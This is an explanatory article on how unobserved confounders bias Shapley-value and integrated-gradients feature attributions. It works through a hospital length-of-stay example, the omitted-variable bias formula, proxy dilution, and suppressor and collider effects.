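# How unobserved confounders distort Shapley-value and integrated-gradients feature attributions

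## Attributions, confounders and the three questions an attribution might answer

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is a function $f$, fitted to past cases, that takes a list of measured inputs, the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and returns a number, the prediction $f(x)$. Its developers train it to predict a real-world outcome $Y$, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or how long a patient stays in hospital. An attribution method compares one prediction with a reference prediction and divides the difference among the features. For example, if a model predicts a nine-day stay for one patient and its average prediction is six days, the method might assign two of the extra days to one blood test and one day to another.

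Two of the best-known methods are Shapley values, which most people compute with software called SHAP, and integrated gradients. Both use an explicit rule to divide a model's output among its input features. People who read the results often want to know about the borrower or the patient rather than the model. That difference becomes serious when the data lack a common cause of the features and the outcome, known as an unobserved confounder. A model trained without the confounder uses the recorded features as stand-ins for it, so the attributions for those features include an effect that belongs to the confounder.

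### Origins and use

Both methods took their present form in 2017. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP explains a model's predictions using a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Other researchers had already applied the formula to models, but Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and they supplied faster ways to compute the values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients for neural networks and tried it on image, text and chemistry models.

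SHAP is now the most common explanation method in several applied fields. Among the healthcare studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 17 used SHAP and seven used the next most common method, an image method called Grad-CAM. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* reports that SHAP was used for 27 of the 47 opaque models with a named explanation method. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of 22 studies used SHAP, with a marked rise in 2025. But in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, only nine of the 61 studies with some form of explanation used SHAP, while 45 relied on simpler rankings of feature importance.

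Figures for integrated gradients are scarcer, partly because the method needs a model with gradients, so it does not fit the tree-based models common in medical work. The 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) had all used perturbation-based methods, the class that includes SHAP, and gradient-based methods were the other common choice. Only four of the 15 thought their methods did what they wanted. Integrated gradients was one of five methods in the benchmark of *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers are still extending it, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to models of gene expression.

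### Shapley values

Shapley's formula imagines players who join a team one at a time. For a model the players are features, and the team's winnings are a number $v(S)$: what the prediction would be with only the features in the set $S$ known. The rule that produces this number is the value function. Analysts have several to choose from, which differ in how they fill in the unknown features and can lead to different attributions. Given a value function, the attribution to feature $i$ is

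$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The square bracket holds the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is an average: go through every order in which the features could arrive, note how much the prediction moves when $i$ arrives, and take the mean.

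One example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, used by Sundararajan and colleagues. It gives the number of pairs in a drawer with $x_1$ left gloves and $x_2$ right gloves. The input is one left glove and three right gloves, so $f=1$. The reference is an empty drawer, so an unknown feature takes the value 0 and $v(\varnothing)=0$. With only the left glove present, $v(\{1\})=\min(1,0)=0$, and with only the right gloves present, $v(\{2\})=\min(0,3)=0$. With both features present, $v(\{1,2\})=1$.

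| Order of arrival | Credit to left gloves | Credit to right gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The feature added last completes the pair and gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders splits the credit evenly. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so SHAP relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

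### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an all-black picture. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, changing all features at once and in proportion. It averages how steeply the prediction rises with feature $i$ alone at each point along the line, then multiplies that average by the total change in feature $i$. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

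Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input because the slope at the input alone can miss a feature's contribution. A prediction can rise and then level off, as a risk score does when it nears its maximum. A feature that accounted for much of the rise would then have a slope of zero at the input, and would receive no attribution if only that slope were used.

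For the gloves, the line runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Everywhere after the start, there are fewer left gloves than right ones, so only another left glove would add a pair. The slope is therefore 1 for left gloves and 0 for right gloves, and integrated gradients gives the left glove the whole credit of 1. Shapley values split that credit equally between left and right. Both methods go from the same reference to the same input, but the Shapley calculation changes one feature at a time, in every possible order, while integrated gradients changes them together. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, and no fact about gloves seems to settle the matter.

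Three properties, common to both methods, matter for what follows.

- Completeness, which writers on Shapley values call efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference receives zero.

For integrated gradients, the dummy property concerns a feature that makes no difference to $f$, whereas for Shapley values it concerns a feature that makes no difference to $v$. Under some value functions, a feature can affect $v$ even though $f$ does not depend on it, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) pointed out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

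For a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, the slope with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i-x_i')$. Shapley values that fill in unknown features from their overall distribution give $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, where $E[x_i]$ is the feature's average. Both attributions are the model's weight times the feature's difference from a reference value, and they agree when the baseline $x_i'$ is the average. If training gives a feature a weight that misrepresents its effect in the world, the full error carries over to the attribution.

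The theoretical argument for both methods rests mostly on properties like these. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of them. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed similar uniqueness for integrated gradients. Other researchers later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supported the claim more rigorously with four new sets of conditions, one of which combines completeness, linearity and dummy with a further requirement about symmetry and monotonicity. All of these conditions concern the relation between an attribution and a function. Neither the conditions nor the formulas for the two methods include the outcome $Y$, so anyone with the trained model, an input and a reference can compute both attributions without any recorded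 outcomes.

### Confounding, and the difference between seeing and doing

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a newly admitted patient will stay. What decides the matter is how ill the patient is, and nobody records that. Call the severity of illness $U$, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1 across patients. Severity raises two blood markers, $A$ and $B$, which the laboratory does record, and it lengthens the stay, $Y$:

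$$A=U+\varepsilon_A,\qquad B=U+\varepsilon_B,\qquad Y=c+3U.$$

The terms $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of each other and of $U$, and $c$ is the average stay. A patient one unit more ill than average stays three days longer. Both markers respond to the illness, but neither affects the stay.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Here the arrows are $U\to A$, $U\to B$ and $U\to Y$. The missing arrows matter as much, because leaving out $A\to Y$ assumes that the marker does not affect the stay. Severity ($U$) is a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the outcome. The hospital's table records $A$, $B$ and $Y$ but not $U$, so the confounder is unobserved. The two markers are proxies for it, meaning features that carry information about it.

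Statisticians have found "confounder" hard to define in general. The traditional definition was a variable associated with both the exposure (the supposed cause) and the outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explained that this definition fails because adjusting for some variables that meet it creates bias where there was none. They based their own definition on the sets of variables that are sufficient to remove the bias, which causal graphs help to identify. A backdoor path from $A$ to $Y$ is a route between them that begins with an arrow into $A$, such as $A\leftarrow U\to Y$ in the hospital example. Holding $U$ fixed blocks this path, but holding $B$ fixed only reduces the bias, because patients with the same reading of $B$ still differ in severity, though less than patients in general. VanderWeele and Shpitser suggested the name "surrogate confounder"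 for a variable that reduces the bias without eliminating it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. The expression $E[Y\mid A=a]$ is the average stay among patients whose marker happens to be at level $a$. The expression $E[Y\mid do(A=a)]$ is the average stay if someone set the marker to $a$ in every patient from outside and changed nothing else. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into $A$ and leaves the rest of the system alone. Pearl calls this surgery, and *Causality, mediation and time* illustrates it. In the hospital, the intervention removes $U\to A$, so the marker no longer carries information about severity, and the average stay is $c$ whatever level is chosen. Without the intervention, a patient with a high reading is probably more ill than average, so $E[Y\mid A=a]$ rises with $a$.

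If the hospital had recorded severity, it could compute the effect of doing from data about seeing. The adjustment formula that Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, used for a graph with one common cause becomes, for the hospital,

$$E[Y\mid do(A=a)]=\sum_u E[Y\mid A=a,\,U=u]\,P(U=u),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when severity varies continuously. The formula compares patients of equal severity and then averages over the severities found in the whole population. Among equally ill patients $A$ makes no difference to the stay, so the formula returns $c$, the correct answer. But every term in it needs the missing column.

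Data from more patients would not help. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation is enough to determine the effect of an intervention without a causal assumption or an experiment. The assumption cannot always be checked against the data. In Pearl's three-variable example, where one variable affects two others and one of those affects the other, no pattern in the data could contradict the causal graph. The same limits apply to prediction models, however sophisticated, because training fits them to observed cases. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) compares seeing, doing and imagining, and still places supervised learning, the standard way of training a predictor on known outcomes, at the level of seeing.

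A feature's effect can sometimes be recovered even when a common cause is unrecorded. Janzing and colleagues drew a graph in which an unrecorded $Z$ makes three features dependent, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ block the path from $X_1$ through $Z$ to the outcome. An analyst who holds $X_2$ and $X_3$ fixed can therefore recover the effect of $X_1$ without measuring $Z$. This does not work in the hospital example, because severity affects the stay directly and nothing the laboratory measures lies between them.

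### Three questions

Suppose the hospital trains a model on markers $A$ and $B$. The model will use both as substitutes for severity. For one patient, an attribution method assigns two extra days of the predicted stay to $A$. A doctor could take that number as the answer to any of three questions.

One question is what the model computes. This concerns $f$ alone, so anyone with access to the model can investigate it by changing the input value for $A$ and observing the prediction. Janzing and colleagues distinguished the true features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and treated only those numbers as causes of the output. An intervention in their sense changes the model's input but not the patient's blood. The SHAP software calls the corresponding values "interventional", which is easy to misread as a claim about patients.

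Another question is what is associated with the outcome in the data, such as whether patients with a high $A$ do in fact stay longer, for whatever reason. The relevant quantity is $E[Y\mid x]$, the average outcome among cases with given feature values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this question and the one about the model call for different attributions, and gave an example of each. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with the application, including any oddities. A cancer biologist looking for genes linked to drug response isn't interested in one particular model, since many others might fit the measurements equally well, and would rather see credit spread over all the informative genes.

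A model can ignore features that are associated with the outcome and use features that are not. If two markers are near copies of each other, a model may rely on one and ignore the other, although both are equally informative. If one instrument records a signal plus some interference, a second records only the interference, and the outcome depends only on the signal, the best model subtracts the second reading from the first. Both attribution methods will then generally credit the second reading, even though it has no association with the outcome. This example contradicts the belief that strongly credited features are informative about the outcome, which *Feature salience* (2026) describes as widespread among users of SHAP and integrated gradients and among developers of such methods.

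The doctor may instead want to know what would change the outcome if acted upon, which is a question about $E[Y\mid do(x)]$. In the hospital example, a drug that lowered $A$ and did nothing else would not send the patient home sooner, by construction. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, gives the example of a subscription company whose customers are more likely to renew if they report more bugs. The reason is an unrecorded need for the product. People who need it use it more, so they run into and report more bugs, and they are also more likely to renew. The association is real and useful for forecasting revenue, but it does not show that adding bugs would increase renewals.

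The two questions in Chen and colleagues' title do not include this one, but the omission did little harm in their gene experiment. They simulated the drug response as a sum over 40 of 1,000 recorded genes plus noise, so every gene that affected it was recorded. Under those conditions, a search for associations has a fair chance of finding causes. But when a cause such as severity is unrecorded, a feature can be strongly associated with the outcome, even after adjustment for every other recorded feature, and have no effect on it.

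Writers who carefully separate attribution from causation do not always ask about the outcome. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. But they define a causal feature effect as the change in the *prediction* when someone intervenes on a feature, while the doctor with the drug needs to know the change in the *stay*. These changes can differ greatly when a model relies on proxies. For example, a drug that lowers $A$ would lower the predicted stay at the next blood test without changing the actual stay.

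People understandably move from one question to another without noticing. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) cites psychological work on the strong human tendency to hear explanations as statements about causes. Learning about the world was also a goal from the start. Lundberg and Lee's opening paragraph lists understanding "the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model correctly. The literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) began with 1,151 articles and identified 56 that used explanation methods for scientific discovery, 39 of which used SHAP. The count of 56 is probably low because an automated filter did the first sorting.

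## How a trained model takes up the effect of a missing cause

The distortion begins in training. Training minimizes prediction error, so when severity is missing from the hospital's table, the model learns to estimate it from the two blood markers.

### What training converges to

Most models that predict a number learn by minimising squared error, the average of $(Y-h(X))^2$ over the training cases, where $h$ is a candidate function. Write $m(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$ for the average outcome among cases with feature values $x$. For any candidate,

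$$E\bigl[(Y-h(X))^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(Y-m(X))^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(m(X)-h(X))^2\bigr].$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which vanishes because, among cases with the same $x$, $m(x)-h(x)$ is constant and $Y-m(x)$ averages zero. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when $h=m$. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore approaches $m$. So does a classifier trained with the usual log loss, since for a yes-or-no outcome $m(x)$ is the probability of a yes.

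Now suppose that the outcome has the form

$$Y=g(X)+\gamma U+\varepsilon .$$

Here $g$ is the causal effect of the features, $U$ is the unobserved confounder, and $\gamma$ is the change in the outcome per unit of $U$. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of $X$ and $U$. Averaging over the cases that happen to have $X=x$ gives

$$E[Y\mid X=x]=g(x)+\gamma\,E[U\mid X=x].$$

An intervention that sets the features to $x$ leaves $g(x)$ as it was, and the noise still averages zero. But the value $x$ then carries no information about $U$, which keeps its population average:

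$$E[Y\mid do(X=x)]=g(x)+\gamma\,E[U].$$

The model approaches the first quantity, but the doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs the second. They differ by $\gamma\,(E[U\mid X=x]-E[U])$, which is the omitted-variable bias in this setting. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result in which the missing variables can affect the outcome through a function of any shape, provided their effect adds to that of the features. The model then picks up whatever part of the missing effect the features can predict.

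If the features and the missing variable are independent, the bias is zero. It can also be zero when they are strongly dependent. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Let $U$ follow a normal distribution centered on zero, let the feature be $D=U^2$, and let the outcome be $\theta D+U$. $U$ completely determines $D$, but $D$ reveals only the size of $U$, so $E[U\mid D]=0$ and the fitted effect of $D$ is correct. This depends on an exact symmetry that can't be relied on in practice.

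### The linear case and its origin in econometrics

Suppose the features act linearly, so that $g(x)=b+\sum_i\beta_i x_i$. Regress the confounder on all the features together:

$$U=d+\sum_i\delta_i x_i+r,$$

where the remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with every feature. Nobody can run this regression without data on $U$, but its coefficients exist all the same. Substituting it into the equation for the outcome gives

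$$Y=(b+\gamma d)+\sum_i(\beta_i+\gamma\delta_i)\,x_i+(\gamma r+\varepsilon).$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with every feature, so a least-squares fit gives feature $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\beta_i+\gamma\,\delta_i .$$

Each weight is the feature's causal coefficient plus the confounder's effect times $\delta_i$, the feature's coefficient in the regression of $U$ on all the features. Because that regression includes the other features, $\delta_i$ generally differs from the coefficient in a regression of $U$ on feature $i$ alone, which affects how the confounder's effect is divided among several proxies.

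Stoker (1983), in *Omitted Variable Bias and Cross Section Regression*, credits the econometrician Henri Theil with developing and popularising the formula, beginning with Theil's *Specification errors and the estimation of economic relationships* (1957). Theil lectured at the University of Chicago in 1954–55, and Zvi Griliches, a student there, adapted the framework for a 1957 paper on production functions, as Nerlove recounts in the memoir *Zvi Griliches*.

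Economists often use the formula to work out the direction of the bias from a variable they have no data on. In one of Stoker's examples, an analyst estimates how income affects a family's spending on food but has no record of gambling, which reduces that spending. The estimated income effect will be too low if richer families gamble more and too high if they gamble less.

The best-known application concerns schooling and wages. People of greater ability may stay in school longer and also earn more at any level of schooling, so a regression that omits ability should overstate the return to schooling. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, checked this using IQ scores for 1,362 young American men. With work experience held constant, adding IQ to the regression lowered the wage increase associated with each year of schooling from about 6.5% to 5.9%, a reduction of about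 a tenth. With age held constant instead, adding IQ lowered it from 2.2% to 1.4%, a reduction of more than a third. The size of the bias relative to the estimate thus depended heavily on which other features were in the model.

The direction of the bias was also uncertain. Griliches doubted that IQ measured the ability that matters for earnings, and an analysis that also allowed for errors in the schooling data no longer supported an upward bias and hinted at a downward one. Calculating the bias from the formula requires knowing the confounder's properties from another source.

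Machine-learning models are rarely linear, and a feature's effect may vary from case to case. For such models, Chernozhukov and colleagues showed that the bias from leaving out a cause equals the covariance of two errors that the omission creates, for a broad class of average effects. One error is in the predicted outcome, and the other is in the weights that turn outcomes into an estimate of the effect.

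### The hospital model solved

In the hospital example, $A=U+\varepsilon_A$, $B=U+\varepsilon_B$ and $Y=c+3U$, so both markers have a causal coefficient of zero and $\gamma=3$. We also assume that severity and the two noise terms are normally distributed, which makes the best estimate of severity exactly linear in the markers.

The markers play identical roles, so they share one coefficient $\delta$. Least squares requires the remainder $U-\delta(A+B)$ to be uncorrelated with $A$. The covariance of $U$ with $A$ is 1. The covariance of $A+B$ with $A$ is 3, made up of 2 for the variance of $A$ and 1 for its covariance with $B$. Hence $1-3\delta=0$, and

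$$E[U\mid A,B]=\frac{A+B}{3}.$$

The division by 3 makes sense because there are three equally precise pieces of information about a patient's severity: the two readings, and the fact that the average patient has severity zero. Multiplying by $\gamma=3$ gives each marker a weight of 1. Measured in days above or below the average stay, the trained model is

$$f=A+B .$$

For a patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, the implied severity is 1, and the model predicts a stay three days longer than average. This forecast is right, since patients with these readings do stay three extra days on average. But a drug that lowered $A$ from 2 to 0 would cut the prediction from three extra days to one without changing the stay. A drug that lowered $B$ would also reduce the prediction but not the stay.

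If the hospital had recorded severity and given it to the model, training would have found $f=3U$, with a weight of zero on both markers, because the readings add nothing once severity is known. An imperfect record would help only partly. If a nurse scored severity with as much random error as each marker has, the score would act as a third proxy and all three would get a weight of 0.75, so the bias in each marker's weight would shrink by a quarter. Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. Controlling for a noisy measurement of the confounder left more bias than full control but less than no control, and this bias remained however large the sample.

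### A weight with the wrong sign

The bias can do worse than credit a marker that has no effect. Suppose that $A$ is a protective substance that the body releases in response to the illness, and that each unit shortens the stay by half a day:

$$Y=c+3U-0.5A .$$

Severity relates to the markers as before, so $\delta$ is still $1/3$. The fitted weight of $A$ is its causal coefficient plus the bias, $-0.5+1=+0.5$. The weight of $B$ is still 1.

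| Effect of $A$ on the stay | Features in the model | Weight of $A$ | Weight of $B$ | Weight of $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $A$, $B$ | 1 | 1 | – |
| None | $A$, $B$, $U$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| −0.5 days per unit | $A$, $B$ | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| −0.5 days per unit | $A$, $B$, $U$ | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |

A patient with a high reading of $A$ is likely to be very ill, and the illness adds more days than the substance removes. The positive weight is therefore correct for forecasting. But a doctor who used it to choose a treatment would try to lower $A$, and each unit of reduction would lengthen the stay by half a day.

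In this example, any protective effect weaker than one day per unit gets a weight with the wrong sign. An effect of exactly one day per unit would get a weight of zero, and the marker would look irrelevant.

### Why accuracy on held-out data does not reveal the problem

Developers usually judge a model on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. This is a good test of forecasting, but it cannot detect omitted-variable bias, because severity is related to the markers in the same way in held-out patients as in training patients.

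The biased model does better on the test. In the version where neither marker affects the stay, $f=A+B$ has a mean squared error of 3 on new patients. A model that gave both markers their true causal weight of zero would predict the average stay for everyone, and its error would be 9. A developer would therefore choose $f=A+B$, which is the right choice for planning beds.

Intervening on the markers can change which model has the lower error. If researchers set the two markers at random, independently of each other and of severity but with the same variances as before, the error of $f=A+B$ would rise to 13, while the error of the constant prediction would stay at 9. Stronger interventions would increase the error of $f$ without limit. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) describes the general principle that a model containing only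 the causal effect of the features has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily strong. The paper adds that other models can do better when interventions are limited. In the hospital example, a drug that lowered $A$ by one unit in every patient would raise the error of $f$ only from 3 to 4, because the markers would still be just as informative about severity. A low error after an intervention therefore doesn't prove that the weights are causal.

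Griliches similarly argued that omitting a variable does not harm a forecast if the variable's relation to schooling persists into the forecast period. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, goes further and calls a correct representation of causes "unnecessary and usually irrelevant for prediction".

A confounded model can also look accurate. The scikit-learn tutorial *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* simulates the wages of 10,000 people, with ability raising both wages and the chance of a college degree. A linear model that included ability explained 97.5% of the variation in wages among held-out people and recovered the true effect of a degree. Without ability, the model still explained 96.8% of the variation but overstated the effect of a degree. Someone who had only the second model would see a high score and have nothing to compare it with.

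A low score would not establish that a confounder is missing either, because unexplained error could also come from a cause unrelated to the features or from chance. In the hospital, the error of 3 comes entirely from differences in severity that the markers miss, but to the developer it looks like chance variation in how long patients stay. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that leaving out a predictive variable generally makes the outcome look more random.

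Data from a different source are more informative. If another hospital treats patients whose markers are high for some other reason, the model will overestimate their stays. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes how a non-causal shortcut improves accuracy on a test set like the training data but fails on an external dataset that lacks it. Pfeuffer and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern with brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They resampled the training data so that age was associated with heavy drinking, then tested the network on people for whom age and heavy drinking were not associated. The network ranked a random heavy drinker above a random other person about 62% of the time, compared with 70% for a network trained on balanced data.

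A failure like this is a reason to suspect an unobserved confounder, though it can have other causes, such as a laboratory that measures the markers differently. Success at the second hospital does not rule out a confounder, because if illness raises the markers in the same way at both hospitals, the model will be just as accurate at the second one and its weights just as misleading.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

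A larger sample brings the fitted model closer to $E[Y\mid X=x]$, which already contains the bias. In simulations with small artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data. When they left the confounder out, the estimated effect of the image stayed biased however much data they used, and a stronger confounder produced a larger bias. The error shrank towards zero when they measured the confounder and included it.

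A second hospital, built to match the first, makes the limit plain. There the markers have the same distribution and the same correlation, but the common cause behind them has no influence on the stay. Instead, each marker really does lengthen the stay by one day per unit, and unrelated chance events add noise with variance 3:

$$Y=c+A+B+\text{noise}.$$

If all the distributions are normal, the two hospitals produce records of $A$, $B$ and $Y$ with exactly the same joint distribution, so no one could tell which hospital a set of records came from, however large the set. Training on either hospital's records gives $f=A+B$. But lowering $A$ by two units would shorten a patient's stay by two days in the second hospital and have no effect on it in the first.

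The two hospitals illustrate Pearl's point about passive observation. The standard solution is to assume that the recorded variables include every relevant confounder, but Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, point out that this assumption cannot be tested in practice. An attribution method cannot supply the missing information because it uses the trained model and the feature values, which are the same in both hospitals.

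## What decides which features receive the credit

The two markers in the hospital example share the credit for severity equally because they are equally good proxies and no other feature in the table provides information about severity. Real tables usually don't meet these conditions, and a feature's share depends on what it adds to the model's estimate of the missing cause when all the other features are known.

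### When a weight is unbiased

In a linear model with one missing cause, feature $i$ gets the weight $\beta_i+\gamma\delta_i$. The bias is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero, and not otherwise:

- $\gamma=0$: the missing cause has no effect on the outcome given the features. Either it never mattered, or it acts only through features that the table records.
- $\delta_i=0$: feature $i$ adds no information about the missing cause once the other features are known. (Strictly, it adds none that a linear formula could use.)

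Statisticians call the underlying result Cochran's formula, after 1938 work that predates Theil's (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022). According to *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009), the link between the missing cause and the feature is the more central of the two factors, although analysts measure it less often. If several causes are missing, each contributes its own product, and the biases can cancel by coincidence.

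A feature can be closely related to the confounder and still have an unbiased weight if it adds no information about the confounder once the other features are known. Suppose the hospital adds a third marker that is just a noisy copy of $A$. The copy is correlated with severity, but it adds no information about severity once $A$ is known, so its weight is correctly zero.

Randomising a feature makes $\delta_i$ zero, provided the feature doesn't affect any other feature in the model. If a coin flip decides which patients receive a drug, and the drug affects none of the other features, then treatment is unrelated to severity and the drug's weight is free of this bias, no matter how many causes of the stay are missing.

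### Cleaner proxies and more proxies

Suppose the laboratory measures $A$ precisely and $B$ poorly, with noise variances of 0.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. The best estimate of severity weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. That gives 2 for $A$, 0.5 for $B$ and, as before, 1 for the population average, or 3.5 in total. Hence

$$E[U\mid A,B]=\frac{2A+0.5B}{3.5},\qquad f=\tfrac{12}{7}A+\tfrac{3}{7}B .$$

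Per unit, $A$ gets four times the credit of $B$. Neither marker affects the stay, so the ratio reflects only how precisely each one measures the illness. If a better instrument reduced the noise in $B$ to 0.5, the same as in $A$, both weights would become 1.2, and credit would move from $A$ to $B$ although nothing about the patients had changed.

The number of proxies matters too. With $p$ markers that all have noise variance 1, each gets a weight of $3/(1+p)$.

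| Number of markers | Weight of each | Total weight | Mean squared error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

As markers are added, the model's estimate of severity improves and the total weight approaches 3, the full effect of severity, but each marker's share shrinks. A reader of the nine-marker model's attributions would see only small contributions and might conclude that no single marker was worth worrying about, even though the markers together carry more of the missing cause's effect than before. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, recommends grouping correlated features and reporting one attribution per group. For the hospital, this would restore the total of 2.7, but a doctor still couldn't learn from it that lowering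 all nine markers does nothing.

Dilution helps when a feature has an effect of its own. When $A$ was a protective substance that shortened the stay by half a day per unit, the two-marker model gave it a weight of +0.5. With $p$ markers in all, the weight is $-0.5+3/(1+p)$, which reaches zero at five markers and takes the correct negative sign at six. With nine it is −0.2, still less than half of the true effect. This improvement also depends on the markers having independent errors. If the same laboratory fault affected all of them, adding more would help much less.

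Deleting a suspicious feature shifts part of its credit to the remaining proxies. For example, if the hospital dropped $A$ and retrained the model on $B$ alone, the weight of $B$ would rise from 1 to 1.5.

### Suppressor variables and collider bias

A feature can also receive credit when it is not a proxy at all. Suppose that $A$ measures severity plus the day's drift in the laboratory's instrument, and that $B$ is a calibration reading that records only the drift:

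$$A=U+N,\qquad B=N .$$

The drift $N$ has variance 1 and is unrelated to the patients. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ gives severity exactly, so the trained model is $f=3A-3B$ and its forecasts are perfect. For a patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, severity is 1 and the model predicts a stay three days longer than average. Measured from the average, $A$ gets a credit of +6 and $B$ gets −3. For a patient with $A=0$ and $B=1$, the model predicts three days fewer than average, and the calibration reading $B$ gets all the credit even though it is unrelated to severity and to the stay.

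Statisticians call a feature like $B$ a suppressor variable: it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. The model should use $B$, because without it the best forecast would be $1.5A$, with a mean squared error of 4.5 instead of zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets credit even though it is unrelated to the disease.

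Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular methods behave in a two-feature problem of this kind. Integrated gradients credited the suppressor, and so did Shapley values, whether they filled in unknown features from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the known ones. The researchers warn that ranking the features does not prevent this mistake, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Their warning applies more to weights than to attributions, because a weight depends on the units in which a feature is recorded, while the units cancel in an attribution. In their two-feature model, with the average as the reference, the typical size of the suppressor's attribution stays below that of the informative feature. In the hospital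 example, the standard deviations of the attributions are 3 for the suppressor and about 4.2 for the informative feature. But the patient with $A=0$ shows that this order need not hold in a single case.

The suppressor's weight comes from collider bias. In the causal graph, severity and drift both have arrows into $A$, which makes $A$ a collider, a variable with two causes on the same path. Severity and drift are independent across all patients, but among patients with the same reading of $A$, the more drift contributes to the reading, the less illness can. Collider bias is this association, which appears only when the collider is held fixed. In a model that contains both features, the weight on $B$ is estimated with $A$ held fixed, so $\delta_B=-1$ and the weight is biased, even though $B$ is independent of the confounder $U$.

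Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, regard suppression and collider bias as "two sides of the same coin". In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both the disease and the carbohydrates raise the glucose reading. Shapley values then make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because it explains a high reading that would otherwise point to the disease. In a second simulation, a high body-mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values suggest a lower risk. Both body mass and the disease affect the two blood-sugar measurements in the model. In both examples, the bias arises without a missing common cause, because the outcome itself affects some of the features.

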